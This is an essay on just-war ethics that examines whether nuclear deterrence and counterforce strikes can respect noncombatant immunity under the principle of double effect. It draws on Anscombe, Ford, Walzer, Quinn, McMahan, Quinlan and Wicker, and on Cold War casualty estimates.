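# Double effect and noncombatant immunity in the ethics of nuclear deterrence

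## What do noncombatant immunity and double effect forbid and permit?

Nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A government that relies on it has to decide what those weapons would hit. A *counterforce* plan targets an enemy's weapons, forces and command. A *countercity* plan (strategists also say countervalue) targets cities and their populations. The distinction is less clear in practice, since airfields, ports and ministries are often in or beside cities, and a warhead that destroys a naval base may also destroy the town around it.

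Just-war ethics, which developed largely within Christianity, concerns when people may go to war and what they may do in it. It forbids intentionally killing people who take no part in the fighting. Soldiers who attack legitimate targets will sometimes kill such people unintentionally, and the *principle of double effect* sets out when they may go ahead anyway. These limits are much older than nuclear weapons, and theologians, philosophers and strategists have argued since the weapons appeared about whether a nuclear deterrent can stay within them.

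### Two rules for fighting

Whether a war is just is a separate question from whether it is fought justly. Two rules govern how it is fought. *Noncombatant immunity*, which philosophers also call discrimination and lawyers call distinction, forbids intentional attacks on people who neither fight nor supply the means of fighting. *Proportionality* requires that the good an attacker seeks be great enough to justify the harm he foresees. An army can break either rule while keeping the other. Soldiers who shoot one prisoner to frighten the rest violate noncombatant immunity, however much good comes of it. Soldiers who level a crowded village to kill one sniper violate proportionality, even if they aimed only at him.

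Just-war writers often call the people protected by noncombatant immunity "the innocent", a word that misleads newcomers. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1956) defined it as "not harming", which does not depend on personal virtue. A conscript who hates the war is still harming because of his role, even while asleep in his camp, but he becomes innocent when he surrenders. By her definition, a worker in a shell factory is not innocent because he supplies the means of fighting, while a farmer whose wheat the army may eat is innocent.

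During the Second World War, many people claimed that nobody belonged to this category any more, because everybody in an industrial nation contributes to the war effort. In *The Morality of Obliteration Bombing*, the American Jesuit John Ford (1944) answered with a long list of people whom the claim would turn into combatants, including piano tuners, dairymen, nuns, bootblacks, hospital patients and children from the age of seven. The Boston area had about 1.8 million people in July 1944. Some 800,000 of them had paid work, and a government statistician thought that only about 300,000 should count as essential war workers. Ford estimated that at least two thirds of the population were certainly innocent. His figures are rough, and he left munitions workers as a doubtful class, but his argument does not need a sharp boundary, because doubt about the status of factory workers is no reason to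 doubt the status of their young children.

### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Noncombatant immunity forbids *intentional* attacks on civilians. If it forbade every act that kills a civilian, hardly any war could be fought without violating it. Double effect is the traditional account of when acts that unintentionally kill civilians are permitted.

Discussions of double effect usually start with a passage in which Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, asks whether a man may kill an attacker to save his own life. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The man who fights back intends to stay alive and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas adds that the defender may use no more force than his defence needs, and may not intend to kill as a means of defending himself. He allows that only to someone with public authority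 who acts for the common good, such as a soldier in battle.

Scholars disagree about whether this is double effect in the modern sense. In a 1937 dissertation, Vicente Alonso took Aquinas to forbid only seeking the attacker's death for its own sake, so the defender could choose it as a means. Ford accepted that reading. Five years after Ford, another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan, challenged it in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* by pointing out that Aquinas writes of officials who intend a killing for the sake of the common good, so in his usage people can intend means as well as ends.

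Aquinas's meaning is uncertain, but his commentators were clearer. Early in the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan gave the example of a doctor who intends to cure a patient and intends the medicine as the means. The weakness that the medicine causes is a *side effect*, a result that the doctor foresees but seeks neither as an end nor as a means. Mangan found that by the beginning of the seventeenth century, moralists commonly reasoned this way about the killing of innocents in war. In 1647, a treatise by the theologians of Salamanca in effect extended the reasoning to all of morality.

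Mangan's own statement of the principle has become a standard one. A person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

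The first condition rules out acts that are wrong regardless of their effects. A witness who commits perjury cannot justify it by the good the lie did. The second and third concern the role of the harm in the agent's plan. A general who burns a village out of hatred wants the harm for its own sake and fails the second condition. One who burns it to make the next village surrender uses the harm as a means and fails the third, however much he regrets it. The fourth is proportionality again. The Salamanca theologians held that the reason for acting must be stronger when the harm is greater, more certain, or more closely connected to the act, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it afterwards, so proportionality requires more than comparing total good with total harm.

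### Two bombers

The standard test case compares two airmen who each raid an enemy city. Each raid kills three hundred civilians and shortens the war by a week. The *tactical bomber* aims at a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people in the streets around it. The *terror bomber* aims at the people themselves, so that the survivors will lose heart and press their government to make peace.

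The tactical bomber meets the first condition because bombing a munitions factory is a legitimate act of war. The terror bomber meets it only under a very thin description of his act, such as "releasing bombs", and fails it if the act is described as "attacking civilians". If the second condition bars only harm for harm's sake, it does not distinguish the two, since neither need hate anyone and both may regret the harm.

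The third condition separates the tactical bomber from the terror bomber. If every civilian in the district were away that night, the tactical bomber's plan would still work, and he would be relieved, but the terror bomber's plan would fail because it relied on the deaths to bring about peace. (Philosophers dispute how far such a test can settle what someone intends.) The New Catholic Encyclopedia's *Principle of Double Effect* (1967) discusses the terror bomber's case, an attack on noncombatants to break the enemy's morale, and concludes that it violates the third condition because it uses a bad means to a good end.

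The fourth condition does not distinguish the two cases, because the deaths and the benefit are the same in both. A better result would not justify the terror bomber's raid either. Even if the raid shortened the war by a month instead of a week, it would still do so by killing people who were harming nobody.

None of this is enough to permit the tactical bomber's raid. If his factory makes buttons for dress uniforms, the raid is wrong even though he intends no civilian deaths and they do nothing to further his plan, because destroying the factory does not justify killing three hundred people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the parallel case of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and cannot excuse himself by saying that he meant only to relieve the pain. On the traditional view, then, a harm of this kind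 must be unintended to be permissible, but being unintended is not enough to make it permissible.

Some philosophers reject the contrast between the bombers. Strict consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they have no reason to treat equal results differently. Others, among them T. M. Scanlon, hold that an intention can reveal a fault in how a person deliberated without making an otherwise permissible act wrong. A defender of double effect can reply that intentions affect what people do next. If civilians take shelter, for example, the terror bomber has a reason to bring heavier bombs, but the tactical bomber does not. This explains why a policy of terror bombing is more dangerous to civilians, but it is less clear that it explains why a single raid, already flown, is worse.

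### Due care

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thought the four conditions were too lenient, because soldiers focused on the enemy in battle can easily avoid intending civilian deaths. In 1977 he proposed that double effect should require a second intention, known as the requirement of *due care*. Attackers must aim only at the military target, but they must also try to reduce the civilian harm they foresee and accept risks to themselves in doing so.

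Walzer's first example is Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village where German soldiers might be hiding. The safest method was to throw grenades in before looking, but Richards and his companion shouted a warning first, which gave any Germans below a chance to come out firing. At one cellar, they had shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman spoke. Her family had been too frightened to answer. The four conditions would have permitted Richards to throw the grenades without warning, since he did not want any civilians to die and the gains across the whole village might have outweighed the losses. But Walzer held that Richards was only doing his duty by shouting first.

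The same demand applies to air forces. Free French airmen who bombed factories in occupied France began flying very low, which made their bombing more accurate but put them in more danger. In 1943 Norwegian commandos working for the British destroyed a plant at Vemork, Norway, that made heavy water, which German scientists wanted for work on an atomic bomb. The planners had considered bombing the plant but chose a ground raid because it was less likely to injure civilians. This choice put soldiers' lives at risk, and thirty-four men had died in an earlier attempt that failed. When the Germans resumed production under tighter guard, American aircraft did bomb the plant, killing twenty-two Norwegian civilians. The unrevised conditions would have allowed the planners to send bombers at the start, because the target was important enough.

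For Walzer, the duty to take risks stops roughly where any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. He admitted that he could not say exactly how much risk is enough within that limit. Due care and proportionality are separate requirements. A raid may kill few enough civilians to be proportionate and still be wrong because flying lower would have killed fewer. Even with every precaution, a raid may kill too many civilians for the value of its target.

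The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Walzer's argument convincing and also cites the customary law rules published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. These require each side to take constant care to spare civilians, give effective advance warning unless circumstances rule it out, and, where feasible, move its own civilians away from military targets. The tactical bomber in the philosophers' example gives no warning. If his raid seems permissible, that may be because the example leaves out many of the facts that matter under the law.

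### The bombing of cities

The bombing of German and Japanese cities revived public debate about these old rules. In 1942 the Royal Air Force adopted what its critics called obliteration bombing. Ford defined it as strategic bombing that targets a large area of a city, a third to two thirds of its built-up area, and deliberately includes the districts where workers and their families live. The encyclopedia article *Bombing, Ethics of* finds more concern for noncombatants in wartime debates among military men than in the ethical writing of those years, and names Ford as a prominent exception.

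Ford expected defenders of the raids to appeal to double effect by arguing that the bombs destroy war industry and the deaths only accompany the destruction. He thought this amounted to telling the strategist "to let go his bombs, but withhold his intention". He seriously doubted that anyone could honestly do that while dropping incendiaries on a residential area, though this part of his case rests on what he found psychologically credible.

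Ford had better evidence in the Allies' own words. At the Casablanca conference, their chiefs of staff had ordered an air offensive to wreck German industry and undermine the morale of the German people. Ford argued that air raids break civilian morale chiefly by endangering life and limb, so whoever intends the terror intends its principal cause, the injury and death of civilians. This leaves a small gap between danger and death, because people can fear a harm that nobody means to inflict on them. The theologian Paul Ramsey later tried to base a defence of deterrence on that possibility. Ford's argument is still strong as a judgement on the raids of 1943, because they spread fear by killing people in great numbers.

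Ford also argued from proportionality, and this argument does not depend on whether anyone intended civilian deaths. The harm was certain, immediate and vast, while the future benefit was a guess. Churchill himself had called the campaign an experiment. If the Allies could lawfully burn cities to shorten a war, so could every later enemy. Ford did not think that saving soldiers' lives, however many, could justify making such a weapon available to everyone.

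In 1956 Oxford proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe opposed it, and after the dons voted her down she published a pamphlet. Its central claim is that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She was equally definite that someone who attacks dockyards and munitions factories as carefully as he can is not a murderer, even though he is certain to kill some innocent people.

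Anscombe argued that two things could make an attacker who kills innocent people a murderer. The first is unscrupulousness about the risks to others. As an example, she printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that English bombers had broken the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of people. Anscombe explained that they did this to trap some fleeing German troops. The second is the choice of target. If an attacker can destroy something only by attacking a larger whole that includes great numbers of innocent people, she wrote, he "cannot very well say they died by accident".

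Anscombe (1961) returned to the subject in *War and Murder*, written for a Catholic collection on nuclear weapons. She defended double effect and criticized fellow Catholics who abused it by treating an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. A passage that appears in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* describes the result, in which the bomber directs his intention by "making a little speech to yourself" about what he means to be doing, and any shedding of innocent blood then counts as accidental. Anscombe objected that what a man intends depends on what he is doing and what he is doing it for, and that what he tells himself changes neither. The philosopher Rachael Wiseman traces Anscombe's best-known book, *Intention*, to the disputes of these years, including the one over Truman.

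### Absolutism and its alternative

Anscombe conceded, as many opponents of the atomic bombings will not, that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, given the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender. She blamed that insistence and did not think the lives saved justified the bombings. When her critics asked whether she would boil one baby to save a million people from a disaster, she treated the question as a symptom of how far people had lost the idea of murder.

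Anscombe's position is *absolutism*, the view that some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes a list of such acts from her later work, including killing the innocent "for any purpose, however good".

An absolutist who believes that some wars are just needs double effect, or another principle that permits some foreseen but unintended killing of noncombatants. Without one, every gunner who shells a position and foreseeably kills the people in a nearby farmhouse would be a murderer, and the absolutist would have to be a pacifist. Anscombe feared that people who think all killing in war is evil, but fight anyway, tend to decide that they have already accepted the evil and need not care whom they kill.

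Double effect also has a *non-absolutist* form, which drops the unconditional ban on causing harm as a means but holds that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, defended a version in which harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans requires a larger offsetting benefit than harming them incidentally. The terror bomber then needs a much stronger justification than the tactical bomber, but could in principle have one.

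Which form is right matters a great deal for nuclear deterrence. If threatening cities involves intending to kill the innocent, an absolutist must reject the threat even where nothing else would prevent a nuclear war, while a non-absolutist may still ask how many lives it is likely to save. Anscombe knew the argument that atomic stockpiles would make nations too afraid ever to fight again, but she saw no good reason to hope for this over any long period. On her principles, even a well-founded hope could not have justified a massacre.

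## When a nuclear strike on a military target kills civilians, are their deaths intended?

Anscombe accepted that a careful attack on a dockyard is not murder, even when the attackers are certain to kill some innocent people nearby. This view is harder to accept for nuclear weapons, because they may kill far more people outside the target than inside it. Suppose an enemy keeps missiles in silos beside a city of 500,000. During a war, a government decides to destroy the silos with a nuclear warhead before the enemy can fire. Its planners know that the blast, fires and fallout will kill much of the city's population. Whether the strike violates noncombatant immunity depends on whether the planners intend those deaths, not on whether any military gain could be proportionate to them.

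Philosophers have no agreed test for whether such deaths are intended. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) contrasted two views of a case in which armies use tactical nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and kill many civilians who live nearby. *The Church and the Bomb*, a 1982 Church of England report, held that such deaths are not incidental, because an army that decides to use weapons of this kind is aiming at those deaths. Others would say that the deaths are unintended, since the armies would have achieved their aims just as well if no civilians had been there. McMahan thought that limited strikes on remote bases might respect noncombatant immunity. A strike on a base beside a city is harder to judge, and the answer depends partly on which test of intention one uses.

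### The counterfactual test and the plan test

People who call the battlefield deaths unintended rely on a *counterfactual test* of whether the plan would still succeed if no civilians were there. The strike on the missile base seems to pass, since the warhead would wreck the silos just as thoroughly if the city were empty, and the planners would be glad to hear that everyone had left. By this test, the deaths are a side effect.

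The philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed that the question needs careful wording. A fair version is whether the planners would still have had their reason to strike if the silos had been destroyed without the deaths or whatever would follow from them. If the planners simply learned the next morning that everyone in the city was alive, they would probably be dismayed, but this would not mean that they wanted anyone dead, because the likeliest explanation for the survival would be that the warhead had failed to explode.

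Someone who intends civilian deaths can pass even this form of the test. Suppose a planner can choose between two equally important bases, one in a desert and one beside the city, and picks the one beside the city out of revenge. He clearly intends the deaths, but he passes because his strike would destroy the missiles even if the city were empty. One also has to ask whether he would have chosen the same target, warhead and hour if the civilians had been elsewhere.

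A more direct approach is to examine the plan itself. The Catholic philosophers Joseph Boyle and John Finnis hold that people intend the end they choose to pursue and the steps by which they plan to reach it. The planners propose to explode a warhead over the silos and destroy the missiles to prevent their launch. Residents' deaths are not among these steps, and no step depends on them. The vengeful planner also seeks the deaths as an end.

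A plan in this sense is more than what planners tell themselves, and it leaves evidence, such as the choice of a warhead much larger than the silos require or an aim point between the silos and the city centre. The planners may have made such a choice because they wanted to hit the city as well. They may also have been careless, in which case they failed to take due care but did not intend anyone's death.

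The weakness of the plan test is that it can count very little as intended. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes a narrow conception of intended means, on which agents need intend only what they believe is minimally necessary for their ends. A victim's death is very rarely necessary in this strict sense. A bank robber who shoots a guard needs him out of the way for only ten minutes, so the robbery does not require the guard's death. If the plan test implies that the robber does not intend to kill, then the same result for missile planners does little to defend them.

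### The closeness problem

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known illustration of this difficulty. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes it at length. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as flood water rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they want only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would have trouble explaining where to draw the line. This is the *closeness problem*. Some harms seem too close to what a person aims at to count as side effects, but it is hard to say what makes them too close.

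Bennett argued in 1981 that even the terror bomber does not, strictly speaking, intend civilians' deaths. He needs them only to seem dead until the war is over, and if they then came back to life, his plan would still have worked. On this reading, he satisfies double effect's condition that the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, although the doctrine was supposed to condemn him above all others.

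One reply is that killing the civilians and making them seem dead are the same event under two descriptions. McMahan answers that people can intend an event under one description and not under another. For example, a bomber who does not know that his cousins are among the civilians may intend to bomb the civilians without intending to bomb his cousins.

It is also natural to say that the bomber kills the civilians *in order to* make them seem dead, so that he intends the killing after all. McMahan objects that this reply creates a problem for self-defence. If someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range, followers of Aquinas want to say that he may fire it intending to stop the attacker, while only foreseeing the attacker's death. But if the bomber kills as a means of making people seem dead, the defender seems to kill as a means of stopping his attacker.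 Someone concerned mainly with war could accept this conclusion, since the attacker is not innocent in the just-war sense and the defender might be justified even if he intends to kill. People who want to keep Aquinas's own account of self-defence cannot accept it.

Foot suggested that anything very close to what people literally aim at counts as part of their aim. If "close" means that death follows at once and with certainty, the deaths of the residents nearest the silos are as close to the planners' aim as the fat man's death is to the explorers'. But the explorers need something to happen to the man's body, and the only thing that will free them also kills him, whereas the missile planners need nothing to happen to anyone in the city. A principle that treats a person's death as part of what an agent means to do to that person would condemn the explorers and the terror bomber, but not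 the planners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged.

### Quinn's revision

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to do without closeness. He concedes that the terror bomber may not strictly intend any deaths. But the bomber does intend the civilians to be caught in the explosion, and for Quinn that is enough to make the bombing direct agency. In *direct agency*, an agent deliberately involves people in something so that their involvement will further his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In *indirect agency*, the agent harms people but either does not intend to involve them in this way or intends an involvement that does not contribute to their harm. Quinn holds that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification because the agent treats the victims as available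 for his purposes.

The strike on the silos is indirect agency, because the planners do not use the residents to achieve their aim. A small change to the plan would make it direct. Suppose the planners time the explosion for the evening rush hour, so that crowds trying to escape will block the roads and stop the enemy from moving its reserve missiles. The planners need people only to flee, not to die. Under the plan test, the deaths would still be unintended, but the planners are now using the residents as an obstacle, and many of them will die in the streets because of it. Quinn's version treats this plan as worse, which seems right.

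Quinn's definition has trouble with other cases. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and finds Sam sitting nearby. To get rid of Sam, Jack invents a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it and is killed by a drunk driver. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, so Jack appears to be guilty of direct agency in a death. Quinn could answer that the harm must come from precisely the feature that served Jack's purpose. Sam's absence served it, while the journey killed him. But then the terror bomber can say that the civilians' *seeming* dead served his purpose, while their actually dying harmed them. Quinn would again have to explain how close the harm must be to the useful feature, the question he had set out to avoid.

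Fischer and colleagues also describe a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. The people she kills were not part of her plan, so her agency is indirect by Quinn's definition, even though she set out to kill civilians and did. Similarly, a warhead aimed at one crowded suburb might drift and destroy another. McMahan considers Quinn's version of double effect the most promising in the literature and presents his own paper as a friendly revision of it. Neither Jack's case nor the stray bomber's casts doubt on Quinn's verdict about the missile base, where the warhead lands where the planners want it and the residents serve no purpose.

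### Descriptions an attacker cannot disown

Anscombe's objection to people who direct their intentions by making a speech to themselves suggests a different approach. An act has many true descriptions, and the agent cannot choose which one others must judge it by. The explorers who say that they are only blowing the man into pieces cannot reject the description "killing him", because anyone who knows what dynamite does to a body must see that blowing him into pieces is killing him. On this view, a person intends some things that he would leave out of his own account of the plan.

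If the missile silos are separate from the city and the planners aim at them with a warhead no larger than the job requires, Anscombe's concession about the dockyard seems to apply. But the enemy might instead put its missiles on trucks and hide them around the city. If the planners do not know where the trucks are and so spread explosions across every district, they still want to destroy only the trucks, and the deaths still count as unintended under the plan test. But "attacking the city" is now a true description of the operation, and the planners know it, so they cannot disown it. They therefore fail Anscombe's test, which seems a point in the test's favour.

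The test is less helpful for cases that fall between these two. When one explosion covers both the base and the city, it is unclear whether the planners are attacking the base with a weapon whose effects spread, or attacking a district with a base in it. If agents could never deny intending a result they were certain their act would cause, Anscombe would have to count the careful bombing of a dockyard as murder, which she refused to do. She therefore needs a limit on which of these results count as intended, and where it falls depends on judgement about particular cases.

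*The Church and the Bomb* drew the line much more strictly, treating the choice of weapon as enough to make the deaths part of an army's aim. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an army that chooses a weapon accepts its known effects without necessarily aiming at them. The claim is more plausible when an army uses a nuclear weapon on a target that ordinary bombs could have destroyed, since the extra destruction then needs an explanation. If the army wanted to punish the city, it intended the deaths. If it merely found the larger weapon more convenient, it did not intend the deaths, but it showed a contempt for civilian lives that due care forbids.

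### Quinlan's flies and Wicker's bees

Sir Michael Quinlan, a Catholic who took these rules seriously, was in charge of policy at Britain's Ministry of Defence from 1977 to 1981 and later became its most senior official. Brian Wicker, a Catholic critic who corresponded with him, describes Quinlan's position in *On Nuclear Deterrence* (2012). Quinlan accepted that any use of nuclear weapons would kill a great many innocent civilians, and that killing the innocent intentionally is forbidden. But he held that civilian deaths in a strike on a military target would be side effects, which the attackers did not want and would avoid if they could. In his last book he explained that a "deliberate" attack on the innocent is one in which the harm to them "is positively desired and purposed". He concluded that limited use could be "morally tolerable" in extreme circumstances.

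Quinlan gave the example of a man who kills flies on his windscreen as he drives down a motorway. Their deaths are unavoidable and perhaps regrettable, but killing flies is no part of what he is doing. *Double Effect* (Wicker 2009, New Blackfriars) accepts the example and then changes it. Suppose a friend who studies insects has asked the driver to collect some flies this way. The driver makes the same movements, but killing flies is now part of doing what his friend asked. Suppose also that the law forbids killing bees, and that anyone who drives down this motorway is bound to hit some. Wicker argued that the driver cannot kill the flies for his friend and then dismiss the bees as a side effect, unless an intention is a "mental searchlight" that he can shine on one part of his act while keeping another part dark.

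Wicker considers an order telling a submarine commander to explode a nuclear weapon at the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk, where women, children and old people live within range. He finds no wording that would make the order lawful. The commander cannot obey an order to kill only the enemy's sailors, because the explosion would also kill civilians. If the order is to explode the weapon even though innocent people are certain to die, the commander and whoever gave the order are answerable for their deaths. Leaving the deaths out of the order does not help, because both still know the explosion will cause them.

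Wicker allowed one exception. If the driver could fit a net that let the flies through but kept most of the bees out, the few bees that got past it would be side effects, and the driver would then have to ask whether there were too many. Wicker knew of nothing comparable for a nuclear weapon. Very accurate targeting would not be nearly good enough, because he required a method that ensured that most of the innocent people survived.

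The argument depends heavily on Wicker's definitions. He calls an effect direct if the agent is answerable for it, and a side effect if the agent is not. Defenders of double effect do not draw the distinction this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, showing that civilian deaths were foreseen and unintended does not clear the attackers of moral responsibility for them. The tactical bomber is still answerable for the deaths of people near the factory. Wicker's imaginary law forbids all killing of bees, so a court could convict the driver without deciding that he meant to kill them, but the rule Quinlan accepted forbids intentionally killing the innocent.

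The net raises the same difficulty. A driver who has fitted it still knows that some bees will die, and Wicker lets him treat those deaths as side effects. Wicker would say that the net changes the description of the act, since the man is now driving with a net. But a bee's death contributes no more to the journey without the net than with it. The net changes how many bees die and how hard the driver has tried to spare them, which are matters of proportionality and due care. A strike that would kill most of the innocent people around Murmansk may well be unjust on those grounds, but this is different from saying that the commander intends to kill them.

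Wicker is more persuasive when he compares Quinlan's reasoning to that of a protester who disrupted Stansted airport in 2008. The protester claimed on television that he had intended to disrupt the airport but not the passengers' travel plans. This is a poor excuse, because an airport exists to carry passengers, and disrupting it largely consists of disrupting their journeys. Killing the people in the next town is not part of wrecking a missile silo, so the comparison fits the explorers with the dynamite better than it fits the planners.

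Quinlan's own case has weak points too. If an attack is deliberate only when the attacker positively desires the harm, a terror bomber who regrets every death has not deliberately attacked anyone. Wicker objected to this definition because he thought intention mattered, not desire or purpose. Quinlan could repair it by specifying that "purposed" covers harm chosen as a means. His example of the flies is also misleading. It illustrates what a side effect is, but it cannot show that the death of a city is tolerable, because hardly anyone thinks a driver needs a weighty reason for killing flies. On the narrower question of intention, Quinlan has the stronger argument about a strike planned only to destroy the silos, but it does not cover a planner who chose the base because of the city or found a use for the people in it.

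### Disapproval and the word "intentionally"

Wicker argued that the choice between descriptions is not arbitrary. Juries decide every day whether a man dropped poison into a teacup by accident or put it there deliberately, and he saw no reason why they could not decide this case too. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe casts some doubt on his argument.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says that he does not care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible, and he tells his staff to go ahead. The programme then harms the environment. Half of the readers, chosen at random, saw a version with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read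 about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about help said that he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending a squad to take a hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, the average rating was 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. People who assigned more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

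Most of these people seem to have meant it when they said "intentionally", rather than saying it only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this by asking 67 people to rank four statements, so that they could condemn him without using the word. About 52 per cent ranked first the statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, while 21 per cent ranked first the statement that he had harmed it knowingly but not intentionally and was to blame.

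These experiments do not refute double effect. Ordinary speakers may use "intentionally" more broadly than philosophers use "intended as an end or a means", and the chairman, who says he does not care, is unlike a planner who dreads what his warhead will do. But the experiments do make it risky to rely on people's intuitions about a case. A jury that disapproved of the strike on Murmansk might call the deaths intentional for that reason alone, and its verdict could not then serve as independent evidence that the strike was wrong. People who think the strike necessary may be just as quick to call the deaths a side effect. It is safer to begin with facts that both sides can check, such as why the planners chose that base, whether a smaller weapon would have destroyed it, and whether they would have changed anything if the city had been empty.

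## How many civilian deaths could a strike on a military target justify?

Even if the planners who want to destroy the silos beside the city of 500,000 do not intend any civilian deaths, they need a reason weighty enough to justify the deaths they foresee, and they must do what they can to limit them. They could have such a reason if the enemy were about to fire the missiles at a city of five million, but not if the missiles were obsolete and the enemy were asking for peace.

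The law of armed conflict contains a similar rule. An attack that incidentally kills civilians is lawful if the expected deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates (Trumbull 2023, *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*). Neither this rule nor the older moral tradition gives a ratio of deaths to advantage.

The Catholic bishops of the United States came closer than most to naming a figure. In their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), they wrote that it would take "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry" to justify a weapon that killed a million innocent people because they lived near a military target. *Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), a note in the journal Theological Studies, quotes the sentence in full. The bishops put the words "indirectly" and "unintentionally"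 in quotation marks, so they may also have doubted that anyone could kill a million people without intending it. But the sentence still works as a judgement about proportionality, for which the likely number of deaths matters.

### Casualty estimates from the Cold War

In September 1974 James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, told sceptical senators that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American missile silos, with a one-megaton warhead for each, would kill about 800,000 civilians (Drell and von Hippel, 1976). (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, more than sixty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.) His department's estimate assumed that people had extensive civil defence and used it. Schlesinger concluded that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks as unlikely on the ground that they would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Some senators remained unconvinced, and an expert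 panel that included Drell reviewed the calculations. By 1975 the department's final estimates for a broad attack on American nuclear forces ranged from 3 million to 16 million deaths.

The Office of Technology Assessment later gave Congress a fuller survey, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which collected the government's own studies of counterforce attacks by each superpower on the other. Some studies covered attacks on missile silos alone, while others also included strikes on bomber and submarine bases. Estimates of deaths in the first thirty days ranged from less than 1 to 11 per cent of the American population, and from less than 1 to 5 per cent of the Soviet population.

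At the high end, about 20 million Americans or more than 10 million Soviet citizens would die if the attacker exploded many very large warheads at ground level, the weather was unfavourable, and people had only existing fallout shelters. At the low end, people would reach good shelters and stay in them. The office thought more than a million people would die in either country even in the best case imaginable.

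Nearly all of these people would die from fallout. A nuclear explosion at ground level sucks up soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb and falls wherever the wind carries it. Destroying a silo in empty farmland can therefore kill people far downwind, even if the silo is a lawful target. Many bomber and submarine bases are close to cities, so blast is also a danger there. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects, and that an attack on the submarine facility near Charleston, South Carolina, would endanger more than 200,000.

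A strike that would be proportionate if it killed one million people might be plainly disproportionate if it killed 20 million, and planners would not know in advance which they were ordering. They can choose the warheads and the height at which they explode, but they cannot control the wind or whether the enemy's citizens stay sheltered. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no government could confidently predict the results of a limited attack, even without escalation. It also warned that military calculations tend to be too low because planners leave out damage they cannot predict, such as the fires that a blast may start.

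The office also considered a case in which each superpower fires ten missiles or their equivalent at the other's oil refineries, destroying 64 per cent of American refining capacity and 73 per cent of Soviet capacity. About five million Americans die, but only about one million Soviet citizens, because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from where people lived and the Americans would have used smaller warheads on most of them. The location of a target and the size of the warhead can therefore change the death toll by millions, even between attacks with much the same purpose and effect.

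The other case is a very large attack on military and economic targets. It kills between 70 million and 160 million Americans in the first month, although the plan does not target the population as such. When analysts changed the plan to target people, deaths rose by another 20 to 30 million on each side. In a war of this size, noncombatant immunity would save only a minority of the victims even if both sides obeyed it perfectly, so the moral case against most of the killing would have to rest on proportionality.

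### Kenny on twenty million deaths

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny considered a Western attack on the Warsaw Pact's armed forces, transport, economy and command, planned so that most of the enemy's people would survive. Defenders of such a plan could say that the civilian deaths were no part of its purpose and were a lesser evil than totalitarian conquest. They could add that the death toll might be lower than the one people had accepted in the war against Hitler. Kenny called this the most powerful ethical defence of the deterrent, but he still thought it failed.

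Kenny based his estimate of deaths on Square Leg, a British government exercise that simulated a Soviet attack. In the exercise, no bombs fell on inner London, but five targets around its edge, such as Heathrow airport, were hit. According to the 1982 book *London after the Bomb*, five million people in the London area would have died within two months. Kenny acknowledged that much of eastern Europe was less crowded, but inferred that an attack on military and economic targets there would probably kill tens of millions.

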